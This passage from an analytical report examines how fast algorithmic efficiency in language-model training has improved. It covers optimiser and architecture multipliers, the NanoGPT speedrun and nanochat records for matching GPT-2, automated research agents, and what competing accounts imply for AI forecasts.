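| The three measured together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

At both sizes, the combined gain was about 95% of the product of the individual gains, so the three changes hardly interfered with one another. This is the best evidence here that small gains can multiply. However, FlashAttention's gain is almost zero when measured in FLOP, so the test effectively covers only two changes, and they deal with different problems.

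The gains also shrank in the larger model, although Sanderson and colleagues classify these techniques as equally useful at every scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the drop may come from how the gains were measured. Rotary encoding lowered the loss by 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.14 in the larger one, yet its compute multiplier fell. The runs were also shorter than a full run of this kind, which takes about 600,000 steps, and a technique that speeds up early training may save less by the end.

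The estimates drawn from published papers are 1.7× for rotary encoding and 1.67× for LayerNorm, close to the experimental values. But the LayerNorm estimate comes from a 2016 experiment on an LSTM, and the rotary encoding estimate comes from comparing two models of different sizes trained for the same number of steps.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, gives a compute gain of 4.8× to 7×. But in their own runs, it needed more compute than ordinary attention. The gain rose from 0.52× in the smaller model to 0.96× in the larger one, which they interpret as a sign that sparse attention saves compute at larger scale. It might, particularly for long texts, but neither model showed a saving.

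### Muon and the claim of a twofold gain

Muon, a newer optimiser, is the best candidate for a recent modest gain that everyone can adopt. Most developers had used AdamW for nearly a decade. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average, m, of recent gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in that parameter, and a running average, v, of their squares. It changes the parameter in proportion to m/√v. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an Nvidia study, that AdamW therefore rescales every parameter separately and ignores how the parameters in a weight matrix work together.

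Muon processes the matrix as a whole. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of each one. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the others and dominate the update. Muon uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to replace M with approximately UVᵀ. This gives all directions about equal strength, so the weaker ones also affect what the model learns.

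Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the FLOP, a multiplier of about 1.9×. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they adapted Muon to large models by adjusting the size of the updates and adding weight decay, which gradually shrinks parameters. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Other developers also adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

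Later measurements only partly support the twofold figure. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser in models with latent attention and mixture of experts, found that it needed 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, and slightly less as models grew. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a smaller multiplier of 1.55× for Muon (interval 1.49× to 1.63×) and 2.01× for a modified version. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, cite two more studies of models up to about one billion parameters. One found a gain of about 1.4×. In the other, the gain fell from 1.4× in small models to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters.

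These studies also disagree about whether the gain depends on scale. The fits behind the 1.55× figure gave AdamW and Muon nearly the same exponent, so the saving was roughly constant over the range tested. But Ramani and Jain found exponents of 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW in a simplified mathematical model. If that difference held in language models, Muon's advantage would keep growing with scale. Their model has no attention and trains only one layer, though, and they acknowledge that it does not explain why the gain shrank in the study of larger models.

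Fitting a separate scaling law to each optimiser can also produce a false difference in slope. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that such fits were unreliable, and gave all the optimisers the same exponents instead. These fits are more stable, but the method assumes that the multiplier is nearly constant, so it can't test whether that is true.

Results at larger scale are more encouraging for Muon. Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. Training the largest model on one trillion tokens, the smaller of their two data sets, takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently outperformed AdamW, especially with very large batches. A batch is the text a model processes between updates, and larger batches let developers spread the work over more chips. AdamW got worse as batches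 grew, while Muon and SOAP remained efficient at up to 100 million tokens per batch. Experiments with small batches may therefore understate Muon's advantage in a frontier run.

Larger batches also reduce Muon's relative overhead, because its extra matrix multiplications happen once per update regardless of batch size. In the small models tested by *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon's calculations took over half of the training time, and AdamW did better on language when the two were compared by wall-clock time. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical estimate that the extra work would add only 0.5% to a run the size of Llama 3 405B, which used batches of 16 million tokens. Existing software repeats some of the calculations, so the real figure would be higher.

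Muon's saving might also disappear in fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models pre-trained with Muon and with AdamW. With enough pre-training data, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, and larger models needed less data per parameter to reach that point. If the same happens in frontier models, a multiplier measured on pre-training loss would overstate what users gain. However, this is a single study, and several developers with a lot at stake have kept using Muon.

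A multiplier between 1.4× and 2× for pre-training seems plausible. Even 2×, spread over the roughly eight years that AdamW was the default, adds only about 9% a year. Muon therefore supports the steady view only if similar gains keep arriving, and some have. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a 1.58× gain over Muon at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for MuonH, a variant that constrains the size of the weights. But *Puro-2B* (2026) measured only 1.19× for MuonH against a carefully tuned version of Muon.

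Tuning probably explains some of that difference. In the study that found 1.58×, MuonH fell to 0.70× when the researchers did not adjust its settings properly for larger models. Irreducible loss should depend only on the text, but their fit gave 0.85 for MuonH and 1.23 for Muon, so the fitted lines are unreliable for predicting the results of larger runs.

Some small improvements still help when added to Muon. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) tested a new way of handling scale vectors, which are small lists of learned multipliers inside the network. The change lowered the loss by 0.016 to 0.019 in three models trained with Muon. At a loss near 2.6, that is equivalent to roughly 1.1× more compute, using the exponent of about 0.05 from the study that measured 1.55× for Muon. The researchers think the gain carries over because Muon still trains the scale vectors with AdamW.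 Improvements to unrelated parts of the recipe can evidently be combined, but a developer would need about eleven gains of 1.1× to reach 3×.

### Mixture of experts may be a third scale-dependent change

Mixture of experts is the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues classify as scale-independent. It replaces the feed-forward part of a Transformer layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. With 256 experts and 8 active, each token uses about 3% of the expert parameters, so the model can store far more than an ordinary dense Transformer for the same compute per token.

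Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, because routing and balancing tokens between experts is difficult in very small models. They took 2× from the literature as an upper estimate of the gain. One comparison, on image models, found slightly less than 2×, another found substantially less, and a third found more but did not hold compute equal. Sanderson and colleagues give 7× to 11×. Their upper figure is the gap in chip-hours between Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 described earlier. The 7× is better evidence, because it comes from comparing models with equal FLOP per token. They also cite a DeepSeek model that matched Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5×.

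Studies that measure the gain at several scales find that it grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a formula in which the gain depends on the share of experts active for each token, the size of the experts and the compute budget. It predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP with 3.1% of the experts active. The researchers fitted it only to configurations with gains below 6×, and it also predicted the higher gains they had left out. Forethought cites Krajewski and colleagues (2024), who estimate a gain of 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP and also find that it rises with compute.

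The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the higher one is for a budget 100 times smaller. An experiment by Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, suggests that 20× is too high for ordinary configurations. They trained dense models, mixture-of-experts models and a new design called NESTOR at four sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion active parameters. In the largest comparison, the dense model would have needed 4.1× as much compute as NESTOR to reach the same loss, and the mixture-of-experts model 1.22×. The dense model would therefore have needed about 3.4× as much compute as the mixture-of-experts model, at roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The mixture-of-experts models used 3 of 24 experts per token, and a sparser design might have gained more.

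The growth may not come from a steeper slope. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when adding experts mainly lowers the whole loss curve without making it steeper. In that case, the gain over dense models could still rise over time, because developers use more and smaller experts as budgets grow. Part of the measured growth would then come from better configurations and part from scale.

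Counting mixture of experts as a 7× gain instead of 2× raises the 2023 total in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction from about 3,400× to about 12,000×, within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer's share of the total falls from 72% to about 62%, and mixture of experts accounts for about 21%. The three scale-dependent changes would together make up about 97%, leaving 3% for the small improvements.

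However, the 12,000× figure is probably too high for 2023, because researchers mostly worked out how to use many small experts in 2024 and later. Gundlach and colleagues exclude these newer recipes for that reason.

### A new architecture with a constant multiplier

NESTOR is a useful test of whether recent architectural gains depend on scale. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, every token uses all the attention parameters. NESTOR divides both the attention parameters and the experts into eight groups, called columns. A router sends each token to some of the columns, where it can draw only on earlier tokens sent to the same columns. Early layers use three columns, and the last block of layers uses all eight.

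Across the four sizes, Chu and colleagues estimate that NESTOR is 1.13× to 1.29× as efficient as mixture of experts. At the largest size it is 1.22× as efficient, in the middle of that range, and the fitted exponents agree to three digits. The gain therefore looks constant over about two orders of magnitude of compute. The fit gives NESTOR a slightly lower irreducible loss, which would make the gain grow with scale if it were real, but as with MuonH, this may only reflect the difficulty of fitting three constants to four points.

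This gain matters because it comes on top of mixture of experts. But Chu and colleagues' FLOP count includes the savings from attention. Under the simpler approximation that many studies use, NESTOR takes 4–8% more compute than the other models, which would remove a noticeable part of the gain.

### Techniques that nobody outside has tested

Many of the untested innovations that a commenter listed in reply to Byrnes come from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-V3 uses a different formula for routing tokens to experts and learns to fill in missing passages as well as continue text. Kimi K2 uses a modified version of Muon to prevent sudden jumps in the loss. Many such innovations together could produce a lot of progress that a study of a few well-known components misses.

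The total depends strongly on how much each technique saves. Forty techniques worth 1.05× each would multiply to 7×, and forty worth 1.1× would give 45×. If interactions between techniques halved the gains on a logarithmic scale, the totals would be about 2.7× and 6.7×. Over three years, these totals work out to between 1.4× and 3.6× a year, a range that includes both slow progress and the full exponential. Some techniques also save little or no training compute. Multi-query attention makes models much cheaper to run, but Sanderson and colleagues put its training multiplier at about 1×.

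Muon, latent attention and newer mixture-of-experts recipes appeared or spread after mid-2023, the end of the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Leaving them out does not weaken the study's account of the 22,000×, but the study provides little evidence about how fast small gains have arrived since.

Techniques that companies keep private are harder to assess. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have missed less widely known innovations. Such techniques could have affected Ho and colleagues' estimate only through models whose developers published the size, training data and test scores but not the full recipe. DeepMind's Gopher, whose efficiency is unexplained, may be an example. For frontier models released since 2023, companies usually publish neither the recipe nor the compute, so outsiders can't run ablations or even calculate the total gain that private techniques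 would have to explain.

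## How the cost of reproducing GPT-2 has fallen

Small open projects publish details that AI companies keep private, including the code, the training time and the reason for each improvement. Two of them track how quickly or cheaply a developer can now match GPT-2. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware, the training text and the target loss, so only better algorithms and faster execution can shorten the run. nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fixes only a benchmark score, so cheaper chips and better training text can also lower the cost.

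### The speedrun and its records

The speedrun grew out of Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. His code took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages. Contestants must reach the same loss on the same chips in less time. They can change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and the software, but not the stream of tokens. Loss varies from run to run, so they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that their average loss meets the target.

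*Modded-NanoGPT*, an Ecosyste.ms copy of the project's page from early 2025, lists the first 21 records. The table shows some of them and two later ones.

| Record | Date | Time in minutes | Main change | Speed-up over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline | |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Rotary encoding, tuned learning rate | 1.43× |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon | 1.26× |
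| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | New activation function, normalised queries and keys, better starting values | 1.47× |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch | 1.09× |
| 9 | November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra connections between layers | 1.32× |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention | 1.43× |
| 21 | January 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches | 1.02× |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes since record 21 | |
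| Latest known | June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes found by an automated system | 1.03× |

Record 7 came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, from version 2.4.1 to 2.5.0, without changing any algorithm. The upgrade cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, a 9% speed-up, which is as much as many of the algorithmic changes achieved. Record 12 relied on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that let the model attend to a sliding window in a much longer stream of text. Previously, the model had attended to everything within 1,024 tokens.

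Most of the gain still came from learning more from each token. By record 21, the run needed 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion for the baseline. Tokens fell 14-fold and time fell 15-fold, so the time per token hardly changed. This fits the 1.1× gain that Gundlach attributes to sources other than fewer operations.

However, this small net figure understates the gains from engineering. Three records that mainly improved execution (the PyTorch upgrade, a better division of Muon's calculations among the chips, and lower-precision numbers) combine to a 1.33× speedup. Other changes probably made each token slower to process, which offset part of that gain. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of later records, attributes about 9 of 28 seconds saved to engineering.

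### Calendar time, record number and effort

The record fell in bursts. It dropped 15-fold in the first eight months, including a fivefold drop in less than seven weeks that followed almost four months with no new record. From January 2025 to June 2026 it fell only another 2.3×, or about 1.85× a year. One reader of the contributor's account had thought the contest was saturated after the first 15× and was surprised that it kept going.

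When progress in the GPT-2 speedrun is measured by record number, the first 20 improvements averaged about 15% each and the next 61 averaged about 1.3%. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found a similar decline in video games, where the size of each improvement falls as a power law in the number of earlier records. But the GPT-2 speedrun seems to have departed from that pattern. If gains were inversely proportional to the number of earlier records, they would have become four times smaller between records 20 and 80. According to a July analysis by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the average gain has instead held steady since January 2025. Record number is an imperfect measure, though, because contributors decide how many changes to put into one submission.

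METR also estimated how much human work the records took. It interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six records that together saved 9.8%. It then asked a language model to estimate the hours for every record and raised the estimates to match the contributors' figures. Since record 19, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and these figures barely changed while the training time fell by 57%. No record in that period contributed more than 8%.

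At that rate, halving the record again would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. How quickly the record falls would then depend mostly on how many people are working on the problem. The steady view predicts this pattern. But METR considers the estimates of hours very uncertain and doubts that the hours needed per halving would stay constant over a wider range. The contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and the estimate leaves out much of the outside research they drew on.

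Before record 19, each 1% gain cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly copying existing techniques. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31× speed-up, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun a factor of 1.6. The baseline was essentially a design from 2019, so contributors could adopt years of other people's research within months.

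The pace of those early records is therefore a poor measure of how fast researchers discover improvements. Gundlach avoids this problem by spreading the roughly 30× gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6× a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, although their figure, unlike the speedrun's, includes gains from better data.

### From $43,000 to $73

The best-known figure for the falling cost of GPT-2 comes from Karpathy's second project. Karpathy (2026), *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, estimates that OpenAI's largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 168 hours to train on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices in 2019. At $8 an hour per device, that is about $43,000. On 29 January 2026, nanochat beat that model's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which together cost about $24 an hour to rent, or $73 for the run. The cost had fallen about 600× in seven years, or 2.5×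 a year, halving every nine months.

The score is an average over the 22 tasks used in *DataComp-LM*, on which GPT-2 gets 25.7 out of 100. Both models have to reach the same score but can otherwise differ. Karpathy says the gains come from better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but he does not say how much of the 600× came from each.

The cost of a training run depends on the number of operations, how much of the chips' rated speed the run uses, and the price of that speed. Multiplying the improvements in all three gives the total fall in cost.

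The change in rated speed per dollar is the easiest to estimate. Gundlach finds that it improved about 11× between 2019 and 2024, from 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour to 1,979 trillion for $3.44. But an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion only with 8-bit numbers or by skipping zeros. The January run used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's rated speed is half as high. At nanochat's price of $3 per chip-hour, hardware accounts for about a 6× fall in cost, or 13× with the higher rating.

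The other two factors depend on how many operations it took to train GPT-2, which OpenAI never published. At their rated speed, the TPUs could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours. Gundlach uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens, or about ten passes through GPT-2's training text. With 1.5 billion parameters, the 6ND approximation gives 9 × 10²⁰ operations, so the run would have used 11% of the rated speed.

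nanochat's *Leaderboard* records a direct count of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the January run, about half of what the eight chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit rating. Compared with the estimate for GPT-2, the run took 21× fewer operations and used the hardware about 4.5× more efficiently. It took fewer operations because it processed about 11× fewer tokens and used about 1.8× fewer operations on each.

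Splitting the 21× between data and algorithms requires another assumption. Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounts for 2× to 4× over the period. He thinks the gain could be around 10× if it includes avoiding repeated passes over the text and choosing a better amount of text for the model's size. If better text accounts for 3×, about 7× is left for algorithms and scaling choices.

| Source of the 600× | Central estimate | Range |
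|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 6× to 13× |
| Better utilisation | 4.5× | 0.8× to 14× |
| Fewer operations | 21× | 7× to 62× |
| Part of the operations saved by better data | 3× | 2× to 10× |
| Part saved by algorithms and scaling choices | 7× | 0.7× to 31× |

The ranges are wide mainly because Gundlach thinks his figures for GPT-2 could be about three times too high or too low. The ranges also depend on one another, because the records determine the product of the saving in operations and the gain in utilisation, about 94×, but not how to divide it between them. If GPT-2 processed 300 billion tokens, for example, the saving in operations rises to 62× and the gain in utilisation falls to 1.5×. A utilisation of 11% seems low even for 2019, so GPT-2 may well have processed more than 100 billion tokens.

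Estimates for the small speedrun model have the same problem. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training became 707× faster on fixed hardware between the original GPT-2 and 2026, and one by Gundlach that it became about 75× cheaper. In both estimates, the number of operations needed fell by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year. Most of the nearly tenfold difference must therefore come from the estimated gains in execution, which are hard to reconstruct for a run from 2019.

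The fall in operations is too small to match the widely used rate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year, which would have cut the operations needed by about 2,200× in seven years. Even the top of the range is only 62×, and the whole 600× fall in cost, which includes cheaper chips, is about a quarter of 2,200×. The $43,000 is also a list price based partly on a 2019 Reddit thread. If OpenAI paid less, the true fall in cost would be smaller still.

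This does not refute Ho and colleagues' estimate, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the comparison holds performance at GPT-2's level. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains grow with training compute, progress at that level should be much slower than at the frontier.

### Progress between the endpoints

The rate of 2.5× a year is an average, and the cost did not fall steadily. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the large GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, at $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The cost had fallen about 64× in roughly five years, and Gundlach attributes about 10× of this to cheaper hardware. It fell another 9× by January 2026. The 2024 and 2026 runs both used eight H100s, so a lower rental price explains a factor of only 1.2, and shorter training explains the other 7.9. The two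 runs had slightly different targets, since Karpathy compared the earlier model with GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

nanochat itself has improved much faster than 2.5× a year. When the project started in October 2025, beating GPT-2 took about 12 hours, according to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. Five months later it took 1.80 hours, or about $43, which makes the total fall since 2019 about 1,000×. As in the speedrun's early months, much of this was catching up. Karpathy adapted most of the improvements up to January from the speedrun.

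The project's log separates the later improvements:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Hours to match GPT-2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | 1.04× |
| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 1.06× |
| 3 March | New training corpus | 2.02 | 1.36× |
| 9 March | Changes found by automated search | 1.80 | 1.12× |

The new corpus, Nvidia's ClimbMix, accounts for about 60% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which fits Millidge's view. The speedrun could not have shown a gain from new data because its training text is fixed. But Karpathy had tried several other well-known corpora, including the one from *DataComp-LM*, and each had made the results worse. Developers evidently cannot rely on finding better data every year.

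Small steps are also hard to measure with this score. Karpathy trained the March model on the new corpus seven times using identical settings, and the scores ranged from 25.1 to 26.8. Three runs scored below GPT-2, although the average was slightly above it. The speedrun uses a less noisy loss target and has stricter rules on statistical significance.

### Automated search

The last nanochat improvement came from software that proposes, tests and keeps changes without human help. Karpathy ran it on a smaller model, and the changes it found also helped the larger one. METR counted four speedrun records by April 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and judged all four ideas shallow or moderate. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had lowered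 the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

These gains are real but small, and some were expensive. In METR's test, agents started from record 78 and could each spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models found no gains that held up in repeated testing. By METR's figure of $2,500 per 1% for human work, people would have achieved about 4% with the same money. The comparison is rough, because METR's human figure covers only labour, while experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, though most amounted to adjusting settings.

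Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search on a separate track, where contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings and aim to use as few training steps as possible. Two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, but when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

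Automated search may therefore make small gains arrive more steadily, because a developer can find more of them by using more compute. So far, it does not appear to find changes as large as Muon.

### What small models leave out

The speedrun's record 21 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 600,000 times less than GPT-3. Some of the speedrun's improvements, especially Muon, clearly work at much larger scale, but others may not. According to the project's page, methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the size of the model's output scores, are unlikely to scale.

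The contestants tested once whether the gains carry over to larger models, by enlarging the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the large GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's code cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the same version was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. Some of the gain was apparently lost at the larger size, although the two tests had different targets. Gundlach also finds that the gains are similar at both sizes but slightly larger in the small model, and suggests that some are tricks that work only at one scale.

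Gundlach and colleagues' ablation experiments imply a gain of 2.85× from 2019 to 2023 at this scale, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8× over the same years. Gundlach thinks some of the difference comes from tuning for the benchmark and from changes that do not scale, but he also thinks his team probably missed some innovations.

Neither project can test the claim that a few changes become more valuable with scale, because both started from a Transformer, as Patel and Han's experiment did. Architectures that perform very differently in large runs may also perform similarly in small ones. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* describes a version of the speedrun built on RWKV-7, a modern recurrent network. This version reached the target loss in about 3,200 steps, almost the same as the 3,242 steps of the Transformer record at the time, though its code ran more slowly. That result can't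 show whether RWKV-7 would perform as well as a Transformer in a run 600,000 times larger.

Frontier training also involves work that a 77-second run on eight chips does not, such as coordinating thousands of chips and post-training. As the record falls, startup and data loading take up a larger share of the run, so future records may increasingly reflect work on overheads that would hardly matter in a run lasting months.

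## What each account implies for forecasts

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows how fast progress has been at a level that frontier models passed years ago. Forecasters need a rate for models that nobody has trained yet, and the competing accounts of past progress give very different ones. To compare the accounts, we can turn each into a simple rule and apply it from 2026 to 2030 in two scenarios, one where the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4× a year, reaching 256× its 2026 level by 2030, and one where it stays constant.

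### Four rules for 2026 to 2030

On the steady view, efficiency improves 3× a year whatever developers spend on compute. Four years therefore bring 3⁴, or 81×, in both cases.

If scale-dependent changes produce most of the algorithmic gain, the gain will grow with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.39, so 256 times more compute would raise it about 9×, and flat compute would leave it unchanged. But the 9× is a gain over an architecture that almost nobody uses now. Compared with the 2026 recipe, there would be no gain in either case unless someone had invented something new.

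Forecasts of gains from data can start from the 1.51× a year that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025. If developers keep finding new sources of good text and tasks at that pace, the gain over four years would be 5.2×. If the supply of improvements is instead running out, and each year's gain is half the previous year's on a logarithmic scale, the total would be about 2.2× by 2030 and could never exceed 2.3×.

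Growth in compute makes this second outcome more likely, because by 2030 a balanced run would need about 650 trillion tokens, more than the estimated amount of usable text on the internet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also cites an estimate that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

The last rule assumes that progress comes in tenfold jumps at unpredictable times, one every five years on average. Large changes came roughly that often in the decade of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, although the latter was worth less than 10× in 2023. Over four years, the chance of no jump is e^(−4/5), or about 45%, the chance of exactly one is 36%, and the chance of two or more is 19%. These odds depend heavily on the assumed frequency. The chance of no jump rises to 67% with one jump every ten years on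 average, and falls to 26% with one every three.

| Rule | Gain in efficiency by 2030 if compute grows 4× a year | Gain if compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 3× a year | 81× | 81× |
| Scale-dependent changes, measured against the LSTM | about 9× | 1× |
| Scale-dependent changes, measured against the 2026 recipe | 1× | 1× |
| Better data, with new sources | 5.2× | 5.2× |
| Better data, running out | 2.2× | 2.2× |
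| Rare tenfold jumps | 1× (45%), 10× (36%), 100× or more (19%) | the same, if small runs are enough to find them |

Byrnes estimates that core learning methods improved by less than 10× in eight years, a rate that would add at most about 3× over the four years. Several of these rules could hold at once, and a realistic forecast would probably combine them. The table only shows how far apart their forecasts are.

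### Where the rules part

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, offers a way to turn these multipliers into something outsiders can observe. Across released models, each tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth the same 15 points, the rules give these yearly gains:

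| Rule | Points a year if compute grows 4× a year | Points a year if compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 3× a year | 16 | 7 |
| Scale-dependent changes only | 9 | 0 |
| Better data | 10 to 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Rare tenfold jumps | 9, or 24 in a year with a jump | 0, or 15 in a year with a jump |

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is closest to the steady rule. This is weak support for the rule, because the figure of 15 points comes from models of different ages. Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so the figure for compute may include some of the effect of better methods. The LLaMA families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest that compute is worth a little over half as much. At that lower value, even 4× a year from compute and 3× from algorithms would add only about 9 points a year.

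This uncertainty matters much less if compute stays flat. The steady rule and the scale-dependent rule differ by about 7 points a year whether or not compute grows, but if it grows, a forecaster can't interpret the difference without knowing how much compute contributed. If compute is flat, the forecaster only has to check whether the index keeps rising. A few years without larger training runs would therefore distinguish the accounts better than several more years of growth. Training runs briefly stopped growing between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but the switch to reasoning models happened at the same time.

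A second test is progress at a small, fixed budget, since a strictly steady 3× a year should appear at every scale. Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 suggest that the operations needed fell by only about 1.6× a year. This is evidence against a single rate for all scales, but only weak evidence about the rate at the frontier.

Comparing successive training corpora would help test the data rule. If data gains are running out, each new corpus should improve on the last by less, and progress should slow most in fields where developers cannot easily generate new tasks. The rule of rare jumps is the hardest to test because it gives a year without a jump a probability of 82%, so a slow year is only weak evidence against it. Several consecutive years with gains of about 3× each, and no change in compute, would be strong evidence against it.

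### Effective compute in forecasting models

Many forecasts of advanced AI estimate how much effective compute it will take and then calculate when developers will reach that amount. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress can move such a forecast by many years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors compared training compute with estimates for the human brain and gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date was more than a decade too late because the report underestimated software progress. Ho says Cotra's more recent estimate is probably somewhere in the 2030s.

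The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the successor to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It starts from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. The modellers extend the trend to the horizon at which they think AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and then estimate the effective compute needed to get there. Effective compute is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency S, and S grows according to

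dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE

Here RE is research effort, which the model calculates from how many experiments a company can run and how well it chooses and interprets them (its "research taste"). The constant β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. In most simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards advanced AI.

Multiplying C by S assumes that software gains are worth the same at every scale. In the model, slower growth in compute also slows S, because the company can run fewer experiments and its AI systems improve more slowly as researchers. But the model assumes that research effort produced all past growth in S. If scale-dependent changes drove much of that growth, the model would still overestimate software progress in a world where training runs stop growing.

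The AI Futures Project says its model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, got a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding with his own parameters, but his overall forecast was mid-2032. He attributed the later date mainly to unknown flaws in the model and data bottlenecks that it leaves out.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make nearly the opposite assumption about compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth slowed from 4× to 2× a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, a horizon that now doubles every seven months would double every fourteen. When they apply the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, AI agents complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability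 seven years later than they would if the current trend continued. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the historical record fits this model and the simple trend equally well. The three researchers acknowledge that their additional experimental evidence is limited.

### Returns to software research

The rate also affects forecasts of what happens after AI systems take over AI research. Economists summarise the question with r, the returns to research effort. Doubling the total research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so if r = 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency.

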